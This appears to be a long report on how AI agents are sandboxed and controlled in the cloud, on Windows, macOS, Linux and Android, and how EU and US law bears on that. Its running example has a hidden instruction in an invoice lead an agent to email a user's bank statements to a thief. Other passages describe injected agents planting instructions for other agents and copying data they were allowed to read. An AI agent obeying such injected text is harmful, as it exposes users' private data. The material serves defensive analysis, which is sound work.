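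The comparison between Windows security software and phone assistants is imperfect. Security companies already had deep access to Windows and Microsoft wanted to reduce it, whereas the makers of rival assistants are seeking access to Android that they have never had. CrowdStrike's customers were also mostly organisations with IT staff, who could at least judge what they were installing. But in both cases the platform vendor sells a competing product and decides how much risk its rivals may create.

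Microsoft's new platform would treat rivals equally, without giving everyone the deepest access, if Defender had to use the same interfaces. On Android, Computer Control could be the shared interface, because it already confines an assistant to approved apps on a separate display. A certified rival would then have less power than the accessibility service can give it today, and Gemini would face the same limits.

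## Agents that run on cloud machines

Some agents run on machines that their makers own or rent in data centres, rather than on the user's phone or computer. Such an agent cannot open Ana's Documents folder, read her saved passwords or watch her screen, because nothing connects it to her PC. If a malicious script takes over the cloud machine, the photographs on her PC are safe.

But the agent still needs the tax papers and a way to email the accountant. Ana can upload the papers or connect the online drive where she keeps them. She can also connect her mailbox, or sign in to it through a browser on the cloud machine. Her accounts work the same way from any computer, so moving the agent to a data centre does not limit what it can do in them. OpenAI's Dots work with more than 4,000 apps, according to *OpenAI presenta Dots* (Luis A., 2026).

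### The defaults that agent makers get

Amazon, Google and Microsoft all rent out machines designed for agents. Their customers are agent makers and other companies, so the agent's maker, not Ana, decides whether to keep the defaults.

| Service | Isolation | After a session | Default network access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock AgentCore | A micro-VM for each session | Amazon deletes the micro-VM and clears its memory | The whole internet |
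| Google's Agent Sandbox | A container behind gVisor | Files can persist, and the maker decides when to delete them | No access to unauthorised internal networks; Google does not specify the public internet |
| Windows 365 for Agents | A full virtual machine | Microsoft resets the machine and destroys its logins | No incoming connections; outgoing ones apparently open |

An AgentCore session usually covers one conversation or job. *Use isolated sessions for agents*, from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, explains that the micro-VM shuts down after 15 minutes of inactivity or eight hours in total, unless the maker changes these limits. If Ana takes an hour for lunch, her session continues on a new micro-VM, and the papers the agent had sorted are gone unless the maker set up storage that outlasts the machine.

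Marking the bank statements read-only in that storage would not protect them. According to AWS's *Security best practices for AgentCore Runtime*, the system records file permissions but does not enforce them, because the agent is the only user of the micro-VM.

AWS also leaves the maker to track which session belongs to which person. A maker that mixed up two session numbers could connect a stranger to the machine with Ana's papers, even if the isolation worked as designed. Code inside the micro-VM can read the credentials the agent uses to access the maker's other AWS services. If those credentials grant broad access, a malicious script might reach other users' stored files without escaping the micro-VM.

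AWS describes AgentCore's default network mode as suitable for "less sensitive or open-use scenarios", so it is poorly suited to an agent that handles tax papers. An optional AWS audit rule, *bedrockagentcore-runtime-private-network-required*, marks this default as non-compliant. Makers can instead put the agent in a private network and restrict its outgoing connections.

Makers can also give up the micro-VM by using Instances, a newer AgentCore option that runs agents on ordinary virtual machines in the maker's own AWS account. InfoQ (2026) describes an example in which several specialised agents share one working folder. Sharing a folder suits long projects, but an agent misled by a malicious invoice could leave instructions there for the others to find.

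Google's Agent Sandbox is an add-on for Google Kubernetes Engine, a service that runs large numbers of containers. According to Google Cloud's *Enable Agent Sandbox on GKE*, an agent's maker has to switch it on for each cluster, or group of machines. Google then rejects any sandbox that does not use gVisor, that runs with full administrator rights or that automatically receives a credential for the cluster. In the terms used for other controls, the sandbox is only available, but a maker who adopts it cannot skip these settings.

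Google designed the sandbox for long-running work, so it can have permanent storage and resume from a saved state. Google Cloud calls its network policy "Default Deny" and says that code in a sandbox cannot reach unauthorised internal networks or the system that controls the cluster, but it does not mention the public internet in that explanation. A maker who wants to stop a script from uploading bank statements should therefore write a rule for outgoing traffic rather than rely on the policy's name.

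Windows 365 for Agents provides a complete Windows desktop, which Microsoft calls a Cloud PC. An agent takes one from a shared pool for a task and returns it afterwards. Setting up a new Cloud PC takes 20 to 30 minutes, so companies keep some ready. Microsoft restores each one to its original state before another agent can use it, but keeps the audit logs. According to Microsoft's *Windows 365 for Agents* (2026), a Cloud PC accepts no direct connections from the internet, which makes it hard for an outsider to break in.

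Connections from the Cloud PC to the internet matter more for the tax papers. Microsoft's listed steps for creating a pool include no network rule. Companies can filter the sites an agent visits, but Microsoft sells these controls separately or in a larger package.

### What the cloud vendor protects and what it leaves to the agent's maker

Under the division of responsibilities that AWS publishes for AgentCore, AWS maintains the hardware and the isolation between micro-VMs, and patches the operating system's kernel. The agent's maker is responsible for its code, its network rules, the commands it runs and its defences against prompt injection. A maker can therefore use AgentCore as AWS intends and still release an agent that follows instructions injected through the invoice.

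One consumer agent that shows how this division works in practice is Manus, a general-purpose agent from a company of the same name. Microsoft's Elaine You wrote in *Windows 365 for Agents unlocks secured, scalable AI automation* (2025) that Manus was using Cloud PCs to let "everyday consumers" create and edit PowerPoint presentations. Manus's chief executive, Xiao Hong, confirmed the arrangement and praised the service's security and availability.

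Microsoft supplies the separate cloud machine, and Manus, which makes the agent, decides which of a customer's files go there, which accounts the agent can use, and when it has to ask for approval. Microsoft also offers agent makers a live view of the screen, a way for the user to take control, and timestamped screenshots, but Manus's customers benefit from these only if Manus builds them into its product.

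Consumers who use Manus probably get fewer protections than a company would. Many of the controls in Windows 365 for Agents depend on an employer's administrators, who give each agent its own identity, set access rules and monitor what it does. Manus uses Cloud PCs that do not belong to any company's managed network, so there may be no administrator to do this.

The difference is largest for logins. Microsoft states that company agents "never reuse or impersonate user credentials". This is possible because the employer can create an account for the agent and share particular files with it. Ana's email provider offers no such account, so the agent has to use hers.

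OpenAI launched Dots in September 2026 and gives each one its own cloud computer (Riley, 2026, *OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents in ChatGPT*). ChatGPT Work, OpenAI's agent for longer tasks, also runs in the cloud by default when used on the web or a phone. Latent Space's *Unpacking ChatGPT Work* describes a virtual machine with a separate Chrome browser that the agent operates through tool calls.

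OpenAI provides users with both the agent and the cloud machine it runs on, regardless of who owns the hardware. Meta does the same with Muse. This lets each company coordinate the machine's limits with the agent's behaviour, as Meta does by requiring Sentinel to approve Muse's actions. But users who want to know what the machine erases, or which sites it can reach, have to rely on the company that also sells the agent.

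OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, launched in 2025 and since replaced by ChatGPT Work (OpenAI, *ChatGPT agent*), had several protections that a cloud vendor could not have supplied. VentureBeat reported that the agent asked before submitting forms or sending emails and refused high-risk tasks such as financial transfers. In Watch Mode, it paused when the user became inactive. That mode would be hard to keep for Dots, whose main attraction is that they work while the user is away.

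### The tax papers on a disposable machine

Ana uploads her tax folder to a cloud agent and connects her mailbox. While sorting the papers, the agent reads an invoice that contains a hidden instruction from a thief. It then calls the mail connector to send two messages, one to her accountant with a summary and one to the thief with her bank statements.

The connector passes both to Ana's email provider. The token is valid, so the provider delivers the messages from her real address. Fifteen minutes later the cloud vendor deletes the machine, including the papers and any malicious script on it, but the bank statements are already in the thief's inbox.

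The reset may not end the agent's access to Ana's mailbox. If she signed in through the cloud browser, a full reset removes that login from the machine. If she connected her account, the maker usually stores the token on its own servers so the agent can use it again tomorrow. AWS offers makers a service that stores such tokens outside the agent's code and logs, which makes them harder for a malicious script to steal, but the agent can still request their use. To end the access for certain, Ana has to disconnect the agent in her email account's settings.

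The same problem arises in business software. The security company ARMO describes an attacker who gets a data analysis agent in Google's sandbox to copy a dataset the agent has never used. The agent has permission to read that dataset, so gVisor receives only valid requests. ARMO sells tools for detecting such behaviour, but the example is sound.

### Controls that could stop the second email

**Limited tokens.** A token that allows fewer actions works even if the agent is completely fooled, because the email provider enforces the limit. Microsoft's Outlook service lets an app create drafts without permission to send them, although the same permission covers reading and deleting mail. With such a token, the agent could only leave the two emails as drafts in Ana's mailbox. She would send the one to the accountant and see that the other was addressed to a stranger. Gmail's permission for creating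 drafts also allows sending, so the agent maker would have to block sending in its own software.

**Outbound network rules** stop a different version of the theft, in which a script uploads the statements to the thief's website. The maker can limit connections to the services the job needs, and the cloud vendor's network enforces that limit outside the agent's machine. However, a rule that allows connections to Ana's email provider also allows the statements to be emailed to the thief. If the mail connector runs on the maker's servers, the message might not pass through the agent's machine.

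A checkpoint that can interpret the request could do better. AWS offers one called AgentCore Gateway, where makers can write access rules and inspect requests outside the agent's environment. If a maker routed email through such a checkpoint, the checkpoint could reject any message to someone not on Ana's list. AWS warns that the gateway's controls protect only traffic that goes through it.

**Confirmation before sending.** The maker can hold each message on its server until Ana approves it. This is easier with a connector than with a browser, because a connector receives a distinct request to send, with a recipient and attachments that ordinary software can read and show to her. If the agent uses her webmail through the cloud browser, the software may detect only a click, much as Android detects only Gemini's taps.

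For Ana's job, a token that allows only drafts, combined with a short list of permitted sites, would probably protect her best. She would have to click once per email. This setup would frustrate someone who wants an always-on agent to answer messages overnight and search the web freely. That person would have to choose between waiting for confirmations and letting the agent send some emails they haven't seen.

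### Privacy on a home computer and in the cloud

In the desktop app, ChatGPT Work lets a user run a task on OpenAI's cloud computer or choose local mode, where the agent works directly with the files and apps on the user's own machine.

The cloud mode exposes fewer of Ana's files to the agent if she uploads only what the task needs. Her passport scan stays on her own computer, so no hidden instruction can make the agent read it. She loses this protection if she connects an online drive that holds all her files.

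On the other hand, the files she does share leave her computer. A local agent with a cloud model also sends text from the papers to the model's servers, but the files can stay on her disk. With a cloud agent, copies may remain after the machine is gone. AWS's *Session management* gives a 30-day retention period for session data from AgentCore's tools, even though each tool's micro-VM disappears after use. Makers can also save files and conversations for longer.

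Storing many people's papers and tokens in one place creates another risk. Someone who breaks into Ana's PC can steal her logins, but someone who breaks into an agent maker's servers might steal those of every customer. A large maker can afford better security than Ana, so her own risk may still be lower.

### Recovery after a mistake

If the agent deletes a bank statement that it mistakes for a duplicate, Ana is better off if she uploaded copies, because the original is still on her PC. If the agent works in her connected online drive instead, it deletes the real file. Most such services keep deleted files for a few weeks, so she can usually restore it if she notices in time.

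A cloud machine can also return to an earlier state. Google Cloud's *Save and restore Agent Sandbox environments with Pod snapshots* describes how makers can save a sandbox and restore it later, but they must set up storage and permissions first. A maker could save a snapshot before every large job and offer Ana an undo button, which she cannot add herself.

A user has more control on her own PC than on a cloud machine, but backups help only if she made them before the mistake. In November 2025 Microsoft began testing point-in-time restore, which returns a whole PC to an earlier state. That is a drastic way to recover one missing bank statement, since it could also undo unrelated changes made in the meantime.

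### Who can read the logs

On her own PC, Ana can read whatever Windows and the agent app recorded. But an agent running under her account might alter or delete some of those records, by mistake or because of a hidden instruction.

Cloud logs are harder for the agent to tamper with than logs on the user's own machine, but they are also harder for the user to see. AgentCore can record who started a session and which commands a caller ran in it. These records are kept outside the micro-VM, in logging services that belong to the maker's AWS account. Windows 365 for Agents sends its detailed records to a company's security staff, which a consumer who uses Manus doesn't have. In both cases, Ana sees only what the agent's maker chooses to show her.

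Her connected accounts also keep records. The second email should appear in her Sent folder with the thief's address and the attachments, unless the agent deleted it.

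## Which users and agents the protections reach

The maker of a cloud agent decides which logs Ana can see, and the maker of an agent on her PC decides much of what protects her there. Recent versions of Windows 11 can run an agent in a sandbox through MXC, but only if the agent's developer has built in support for it. In a company, administrators can also set rules for the agents on employees' computers, but Ana has no administrator to do this for her at home.

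### OpenClaw's move to MXC

OpenClaw, open-source software created by the programmer Peter Steinberger, can carry out multi-step tasks on its own, according to Microsoft. It has broad access to the user's computer, so the hundreds of security advisories that Zhang and colleagues collected about its code are a serious concern. In early 2026, researchers also found malicious add-ons in ClawHub, its online store, and thousands of copies of OpenClaw that strangers could reach over the internet. A home router normally blocks such connections, but Datawhale, an open-source learning community, warns that port forwarding can expose the agent.

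Steinberger approached Microsoft informally about working together, according to Petri's *How Microsoft Execution Containers Define Boundaries for AI Agents*. Microsoft then helped build a Windows app for OpenClaw, which became a test case for MXC. In June 2026, Microsoft announced that both main parts of OpenClaw, the gateway and the node, now ran on Windows with MXC. The gateway receives the user's messages and assigns work, and the node acts on a particular device.

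The project's own documentation describes a less automatic setup. OpenClaw's *Mxc plugin* lists MXC as a separate add-on that runs commands in a process container, and someone has to configure its policy files. OpenClaw's March guide, *Sandboxing* (2026), describes sandboxing in general as optional. When sandboxing is off, the agent's tools run directly on the user's computer. The gateway runs there whether sandboxing is on or off.

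Both accounts may be right. Microsoft may have meant the new Windows app, while the add-on serves people who installed OpenClaw another way. OpenClaw also offers a command-line installer and recommends running the gateway in Linux inside Windows for the best compatibility. Two people with identical PCs could therefore have very different protection, depending on how they installed OpenClaw.

### Agent makers that have adopted MXC

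When MXC became generally available in October 2026, Millward listed seven products that supported it and named nine more that would follow.

| Support in October 2026 | Support still to come |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's Codex | Anthropic's Claude Code |
| GitHub Copilot | Manus |
| OpenClaw | Perplexity |
| Replit | Hermes Agent |
| LM Studio | Simular |
| Nvidia's OpenShell | Raycast |
| Unsloth | Box, Egnyte and Heidi Health |

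Most products in the first column are for programmers or for people who run AI models on their own computers. OpenClaw comes closest to a general personal assistant. Manus and Perplexity, which many people use without any technical knowledge, are in the second column.

A partnership announcement can come months before the protection does. In June, Microsoft quoted Manus's product chief praising MXC and said that Hermes Agent would use it in a new Windows app. Four months later, MXC support had not yet arrived in either Manus or Hermes Agent.

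"Support" also doesn't specify how much of an agent MXC confines. A developer can put the whole agent in a container or only the code it generates. GitHub uses MXC the second way in its command-line agent. On its developer page, Microsoft says only that a coding agent's tool calls "can" run inside containers. A developer could use MXC for Python scripts, leave the mail connector outside the container, and still truthfully advertise support.

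MXC's latency gives developers a small reason to leave it out. Unsloth reports 164 milliseconds per tool call with MXC, compared with 110 for Seatbelt on the Mac and 50 for bubblewrap on Linux. Over 300 calls, MXC would take about 49 seconds, which few people would notice in an hour-long job.

Ana's edition of Windows may matter too. SC Media's *Microsoft introduces execution containers for AI agents* reported in June that MXC would come first to the Enterprise and Pro editions. Most home PCs run Windows Home. By October, Unsloth was telling users that MXC came with Windows 11 24H2 and later, and it did not exclude any edition.

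### Sandboxes that agent makers build themselves

An agent can be well confined without MXC if its maker has built a sandbox for it. *Inside the Codex sandbox* (Bolin, 2026) explains that Codex has one on macOS, Linux and Windows. It is on by default, but users can remove it by choosing full access. Bolin also describes a separate command that runs other programs in the same sandbox, using an MCP server as the example. This could confine some of the outside tools that Codex otherwise leaves unconfined, but only for users who know the command and start the server with it.

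Anthropic made the opposite choice for Claude Code, where the user has to turn the sandbox on. The sandbox then limits shell commands and any programs they start. According to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, it does not cover Claude's file tools, MCP servers or hooks (scripts that run automatically at set moments). Claude's file-editing tool may therefore still have access to a folder that is closed to shell commands, unless a separate permission rule forbids it.

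If the sandbox cannot start, for example because a required program is missing, Claude Code by default runs commands without it. One setting makes Claude Code quit instead, and another stops it from retrying a blocked command outside the sandbox. Sandboxing is optional for individual users, but companies can require it for all their programmers through centrally managed settings.

Since August, new Claude Code sessions on consumer plans have used auto mode, in which a second model reviews risky actions. These users therefore rely on a model's judgement by default, although Claude Code also includes a sandbox whose restrictions would still apply if that judgement were wrong. Auto mode covers some actions that the sandbox doesn't, so the two work best together.

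Claude Cowork is stricter because it gives every user a virtual machine by default. That suits the office workers it is made for, who are more like Ana than programmers are.

Anthropic also publishes sandbox-runtime, the open-source software behind Claude Code's sandbox, so that other developers can confine their own agents and MCP servers. It stops these programs from connecting to the network or changing files unless someone permits it, but lets them read most files. Like MXC, it helps Ana only if her agent's maker uses it or she sets it up herself.

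Some makers offer weaker checks under a similar name. Unsloth has two levels of sandbox security. The high level uses the operating system's sandbox, while the low level searches the text of each tool call for dangerous commands, such as one that deletes whole folders. A script that deletes the same files in an unfamiliar way might get past that search, but an operating system sandbox would block the deletion however the script was written.

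### What companies can find, block and require

Companies that use Windows can buy several services for controlling agents. Intune manages the settings on employees' devices, Entra manages their logins, and Agent 365 tracks agents and can find them on employees' PCs, starting with OpenClaw. Microsoft also launched Scout, a work assistant built on OpenClaw's architecture that follows company policies through Agent 365. Someone who runs OpenClaw at home gets a similar design without those policies.

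Microsoft announced further controls in November 2026 at Ignite, its conference for IT staff. Burgerhout (2026), in *Microsoft Ignite 2026*, sorted many of them by status and found almost all were still in preview, often a private preview that most customers could not use.

| Control | Status in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Finding agents through Intune and keeping devices with unapproved ones away from company data | Preview |
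| Managing MXC process containers | Preview |
| Recording what an agent does before enforcing limits | Released |
| Defender protection for agents while they run | Released for companies with Defender for Endpoint P2 |
| Windows baseline protection | Private preview according to Burgerhout |
| A platform for security products that depends less on kernel access | Released |

The last two help secure Windows in general but do not limit which files an agent can open. *Microsoft Expands Windows Security for AI and Enterprise IT* (Noureen, 2026) describes baseline protection as a preview. Baseline protection combines existing protections such as Secure Boot, which checks the software that starts the PC, into one state that a company can measure.

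If an employee installs an unapproved agent on a work laptop, Agent 365 reports it to Intune, which marks the laptop as noncompliant, and Entra then blocks the laptop from company data. Companies already treat laptops with outdated software this way. This protects the company more than the employee, because the agent can keep running and reading whatever is on the disk, including private photographs. Burgerhout also points out that Microsoft has not explained how it finds agents or what counts as one. A short script that sends files to a model and runs the model's answers is also an agent, but may be hard to recognise.

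Microsoft said in June that companies could use Intune to require MXC isolation, but it is uncertain how this would work for an agent whose developer has not adopted MXC. According to Millward, the new Intune policies manage the containers of agents that already use MXC and control how Windows evaluates their requests to create one. An agent that does not use MXC makes no such requests. Administrators could still forbid that agent, but even under strict company rules they probably could not put it into a container unless its developer adopted MXC.

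The Defender protection depends less on the developer's cooperation. Administrators can set it to record or block suspicious activity. Burgerhout lists agent-level protection for Claude Code, Claude Desktop and GitHub Copilot, among others, and network-based protection for OpenClaw and ChatGPT's desktop app. Network-based protection may miss damage that stays on the PC, such as a deleted file.

### What Defender gives households

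Ana gets more limited protection. Microsoft says Defender, the antivirus program included in Windows, protects agents in real time against prompt injection and other threats, including for consumers who use it as their main antivirus. Defender is the broadest of Microsoft's new protections for agents at home because it is on by default and doesn't require the agent's developer to adopt anything.

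Defender's detection is also much weaker than containment, because it can stop only the attacks it recognises. It might detect the hidden instruction in the invoice if it resembled known attacks, but a thief could reword the instruction. It would not catch the agent's own mistakes. Microsoft's June announcement gives no figures for how many injections Defender catches.

Some households lack even this protection, because Defender normally stops real-time scanning when someone installs another antivirus program, and many new PCs come with a trial of one. Ana would then be protected only if that program's maker had added a similar defence.

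The protection that Microsoft released to companies in November requires a business licence. It is unclear how much of it the consumer version includes, and whether Ana's Defender monitors an agent's actions or only scans what the agent reads.

For households, the lack of an administrator is a bigger problem than the lack of technology. Microsoft could use the agent discovery tools it is building for companies to warn Ana that an agent on her PC runs outside any container. She could act on the warning without understanding policies.

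### Windows 10, older Macs and Linux

MXC's process container needs Windows 11 24H2 or later, but OpenClaw's Windows app also installs on Windows 10 versions released since late 2020. Users of those PCs, and of Windows 11 PCs without the 24H2 update, can therefore run the agent but not Microsoft's sandbox.

This affects many people. StatCounter, which estimates market share from website visits, put Windows 10 at about 40 percent of Windows desktop use when Microsoft ended regular support in October 2025. A month later Jeffrey Clarke, Dell's chief operating officer, estimated that about 500 million PCs could run Windows 11 but had not been upgraded, and that another 500 million were too old to run it. Both estimates are a year old, and the numbers have presumably fallen since. They also include office computers, and most users of these PCs probably do not run an agent.

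Microsoft initially offered households one more year of security updates for Windows 10, until October 2026. Any agent is riskier to run on a PC that no longer gets updates, because malicious code could escape through an unpatched kernel flaw even if the agent maker's sandbox still works.

Apple ended support for Intel Macs with macOS 26, so their owners cannot get the folder choices that Apple is testing in macOS 27.3. They still get prompts for Documents and other protected folders, whatever agent they install. Older Android phones also lack the new protection, but this matters less because they don't have Computer Control, the new form of access that an assistant could misuse. Apps on those phones can still ask for the older accessibility service.

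Linux has good sandboxing tools but no single vendor to turn them on for everyone. MXC can use bubblewrap only if it is already installed, according to the project page, *Microsoft eXecution Container (MXC)*. Unsloth offers to install bubblewrap when the user selects high security, whereas on a Mac it turns on Seatbelt automatically. In Claude Code, if a user has turned the sandbox on but bubblewrap is missing, the agent by default runs commands without a sandbox.

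## Regulation compared with platform defaults

No vendor can turn on a sandbox for every Linux user, but a law can bind Microsoft, Apple, Google and every company that sells a Linux system. The EU and several US states have passed laws that apply to AI agents or the systems they run on, though most of these govern how companies test AI models and what they disclose. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) comes closest to regulating containment, because it requires operating system makers to ship secure defaults.

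### What the Cyber Resilience Act requires

The European Union's CRA, formally *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2024), covers hardware and software that companies supply in the EU as part of a business, even if they charge nothing. That includes Windows, macOS, Android, iOS and most commercial agent apps. Manufacturers must supply these products "with a secure by default configuration". They must also turn on automatic security updates by default where appropriate, give attackers as few ways in as possible, and protect stored data from unauthorised access.

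The CRA does not define "secure by default". Each manufacturer assesses the risks of its own product, including those from "reasonably foreseeable use", and decides how to meet the requirements. By late 2027, running AI agents on Windows will almost certainly be a foreseeable use, so Microsoft's assessment should consider an agent that inherits the user's rights. Microsoft could conclude that such an agent needs a sandbox or that a warning in the instructions is enough, and the CRA's text does not clearly rule out either conclusion.

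Most of the duties apply from December 11, 2027. Products on the market by then are exempt until the manufacturer makes a "substantial modification", a change that affects their compliance or their intended purpose. Adding an agent to an operating system might count as one.

Reporting duties began earlier, on September 11, 2026, and also apply to older products. A manufacturer that learns attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must alert the authorities within 24 hours and send details within 72. A final report is due 14 days after a fix becomes available. The manufacturer must also inform affected users.

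It is unclear whether prompt injection counts as such a flaw. The CRA defines a vulnerability as a "weakness, susceptibility or flaw" that a threat can exploit, and an agent's tendency to obey hidden text in an invoice seems to fit. But the CRA also bans products with known exploitable vulnerabilities, and no model resists every injection, so a strict reading would keep all agents off the market. A manufacturer could argue that a weakness is exploitable only if an attacker can use it under practical conditions, which a good sandbox may prevent. Under that reading, manufacturers would have a reason to contain their agents. The European Commission published more than 80 pages of guidance in July 2026, but Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) notes that it is not binding, so courts may have to settle such questions.

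The maximum fine is €15 million or 2.5 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €300 billion, the maximum would be €7.5 billion. Authorities can also order a recall, and consumer organisations can sue on behalf of many people.

### Products outside the CRA

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) lets a company release unfinished software that breaks its rules if the company labels the software clearly and offers it only for as long as testing requires. Copilot Actions and the macOS betas could probably use this exception. The CRA sets no maximum length for testing, and by late 2026 Microsoft had kept its agent accounts in preview for more than a year.

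The CRA covers cloud services only if a product needs them to work and its manufacturer is responsible for them. The virtual machine behind Muse probably qualifies when someone uses Meta's phone app, because the app could do little without it. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the Commission's guidance interprets the CRA as covering software that runs on the user's side but not software that people only access remotely, so the CRA probably does not protect Ana if she uses an agent only through its website. A separate EU law requires larger cloud companies to secure their own systems, but not to limit what an agent does in her mailbox.

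Open-source software is exempt from the CRA if its makers do not earn money from it. OpenClaw, which has hundreds of security advisories, may therefore be exempt, depending on how its makers finance it. Organisations that support open-source projects meant for commercial use have lighter duties, and authorities cannot fine them. The exemption spares volunteers duties they could not meet, but it gives their users less protection.

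### The draft standard for operating systems

Engineers need more detail than "secure by default", and European standards bodies are supposed to provide it. ETSI is writing many of the CRA standards and says it intends them to become harmonised standards. Once they do, authorities will presume that a product built to them complies with the law. The CRA lists operating systems as important products, so their manufacturers need an outside assessment unless they follow a harmonised standard.

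ETSI's *Essential cybersecurity requirements for operating systems* (2026), an interim draft from April, has a clause on default settings that requires authentication and authorisation for "security-relevant assets", such as a device's cryptographic key. The clause also requires manufacturers to protect or disable debugging and management interfaces, unless older software needs them.

An agent running under Ana's account could satisfy the authorisation rule without any sandbox, because it inherits her rights. Elsewhere the draft defines least privilege, the principle that users and programs should have only the permissions they need. That principle would suit agents much better than the authorisation rule, but the clause on defaults does not apply it to the programs a user installs.

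The wording may still change. The comment period for a later version, ETSI's *Cybersecurity requirements for operating systems* (2026), ended on October 25. cyberresilienceact.eu's *What the 17 draft CRA product standards require* (2026) reports that on November 11 all 17 drafts were awaiting a formal vote and none was yet a harmonised standard. Most products have no standard of their own and will rely on general ones that are still in development. Agent apps are probably among them, since the CRA's list of important products mentions virtual assistants only for smart homes.

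### The AI Act after the Digital Omnibus

The European Commission says that the AI Act's rules for AI systems and general-purpose models also apply to agents. The strictest rules are for high-risk systems, which need human oversight, logs and protection against attacks. Ana's agent is probably not high-risk. High-risk uses include hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, and the law firm Arthur Cox explains that under the Commission's draft guidelines, whether a system is high-risk depends on its intended purpose. A general assistant used to sort invoices would therefore not qualify, unlike an agent sold to screen job applicants.

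In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) describes this as the most significant change. Stand-alone systems now have until December 2, 2027 to comply, instead of August 2, 2026, and AI built into regulated products such as machinery has until August 2028.

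The Omnibus left the duties for general-purpose models in place. Since August 2025, developers of the most capable models have had to test them against attacks, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. These duties may make an agent harder to manipulate, but they do not require Microsoft or Apple to restrict what a manipulated agent can open on Windows or macOS. The AI Act applies to operating system vendors only for AI that they provide or use themselves.

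*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) concludes that high-risk agents cannot currently meet the AI Act's essential requirements if their behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace. It advises providers to start with a complete inventory of an agent's external actions, data flows and connected systems, and of the people it affects. Most of that inventory would also help a developer write a sandbox policy.

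### Liability for damage

The new EU Product Liability Directive lets people claim compensation for damage from a defective product without proving that the manufacturer was careless. It explicitly counts software as a product. EU countries have until December 9, 2026 to put it into national law, and it applies only to products placed on the market after that date.

Suppose Ana's agent deletes her only copy of a private bank statement. The directive covers the destruction of personal data, so she could claim the cost of restoring it. If she can restore it from a backup for free, she has probably lost nothing the directive would compensate. If the agent instead emails her statements to a thief who empties her account, the directive helps her much less, because it does not cover purely financial loss or a breach of privacy. Data protection law or her bank's fraud rules might cover those harms.

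She would also have to show that a product was defective. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and they presume a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule relevant to the damage. A clear CRA requirement for containment would therefore help her, while a vague one would leave the two sides to argue over what "secure by default" means. She could sue the agent's maker, but a claim against Microsoft would be harder if Windows had only opened files her account was allowed to open.

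### The American frontier laws

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required the largest developers of advanced models to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, with similar duties and a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027 and adds annual independent audits from 2028.

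These laws target much larger harms than a stolen bank statement. California's, for instance, defines a catastrophic risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A developer might describe sandboxes in its published safety plan, but none of the three laws requires a sandbox on a customer's computer.

| Law | Binds operating system vendors | Binds model developers | Containment on the user's device |
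|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act | Yes, mainly from December 2027 | For apps and other products they supply | Secure defaults, with no specific rule for agents |
| AI Act | Only for their own AI | Yes | None for ordinary personal agents |
| Product Liability Directive | Yes | Yes | None, but some damage leads to compensation |
| California, New York and Illinois laws | Only if they develop frontier models | Yes, the largest | None |

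### Government standards for agent security

Governments have also worked on agent security without passing laws. In January 2025 the US AI Safety Institute, part of NIST, published tests in which new attacks raised the success rate of agent hijacking from 11 to 81 percent. The tests used a 2024 version of Claude, so the numbers are out of date, but they show how misleading a test with old attacks can be.

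NIST began drafting security controls for AI systems, including agents, in August 2025. In January 2026 it asked the public how to secure agents, and in February it started an AI Agent Standards Initiative and released a paper on agent identity. Britain issued a voluntary code of practice for AI security in January 2025, which ETSI developed into a standard. A year after Britain's code, Singapore issued a framework for agents that recommends limiting the tools and data they can access.

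None of this binds a company that sells an agent to consumers, but it could influence consumer products indirectly. US federal agencies have to follow NIST's general security controls on their own systems, so a vendor that wants their business may build a control for them and then include it in every edition of its software. The CRA standards are voluntary too, but companies that follow them will gain a legal advantage once the EU recognises the standards.

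### What happened with default passwords

Lawmakers have regulated a security default before. In 2016 the Mirai malware took over hundreds of thousands of cameras, routers and other devices by trying about 60 common factory logins. In 2018 California passed a law requiring reasonable security in connected devices, which took effect in 2020. Manufacturers can comply by giving each device its own password or by making the owner set one before first use. Britain went further and banned universal default passwords from April 29, 2024. It also requires manufacturers and importers to tell customers how long a product will get security updates.

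The laws led to a change in at least one operating system. In April 2022 Raspberry Pi, a British maker of small computers, removed the default user account "pi" from its system and began asking people to create their own account when they first started the computer. It explained that some countries were introducing laws against default logins. California's law was already in force, but the British ban didn't take effect until two years later. A company that sells the same product everywhere has good reason to follow the strictest rule early.

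There is little evidence of the laws' overall effect, and no good estimate of how many break-ins either one prevented. Neither has led to a well-known fine, which could mean that most manufacturers comply or that authorities rarely check. In California, only public lawyers such as the attorney general can enforce the law, so a customer with an insecure camera cannot sue under it.

Both laws also left devices already in use unchanged. In late 2023, attackers got into industrial controllers at several American water utilities, apparently because the controllers still had the factory password 1111. Mirai's successors had meanwhile begun exploiting software flaws as well as passwords, much as criminals found other methods when Microsoft blocked Office macros.

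Default passwords were easy to regulate because an inspector can buy two cameras and compare their passwords in minutes, and a unique password costs the manufacturer very little. A rule that new programs may not open the Documents folder without permission would be almost as easy to test, but a rule that an agent must be "adequately contained" would be much harder.

### Speed and reach

Apple announced new controls for Full Disk Access on October 2, 2026 and released them in beta 45 days later, on November 16. The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and its main high-risk duties will now apply in December 2027, 40 months later. This comparison makes Apple look faster than it was, because a beta protects only the people who test it, and Apple can still change or drop the controls before release. The AI Act's duties will bind every company they cover.

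Vendors can also be slow, as Microsoft's year-old preview of agent accounts shows. Legislators can move quickly when the question is narrow. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an online guide to the changes, notes that the act that postponed the high-risk duties also added two bans, which apply from December 2, 2026, just over four months after the act was published. The bans concern sexual images, and lawmakers could easily describe what they wanted to stop.

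A vendor's default can cover software that no law regulates. The folder permission prompts that Apple added to macOS in October 2019 applied to commercial apps, hobby projects and programs from companies that no European authority could fine. OpenClaw may be exempt from the CRA, but on a Mac it still needs permission to open the Documents folder.

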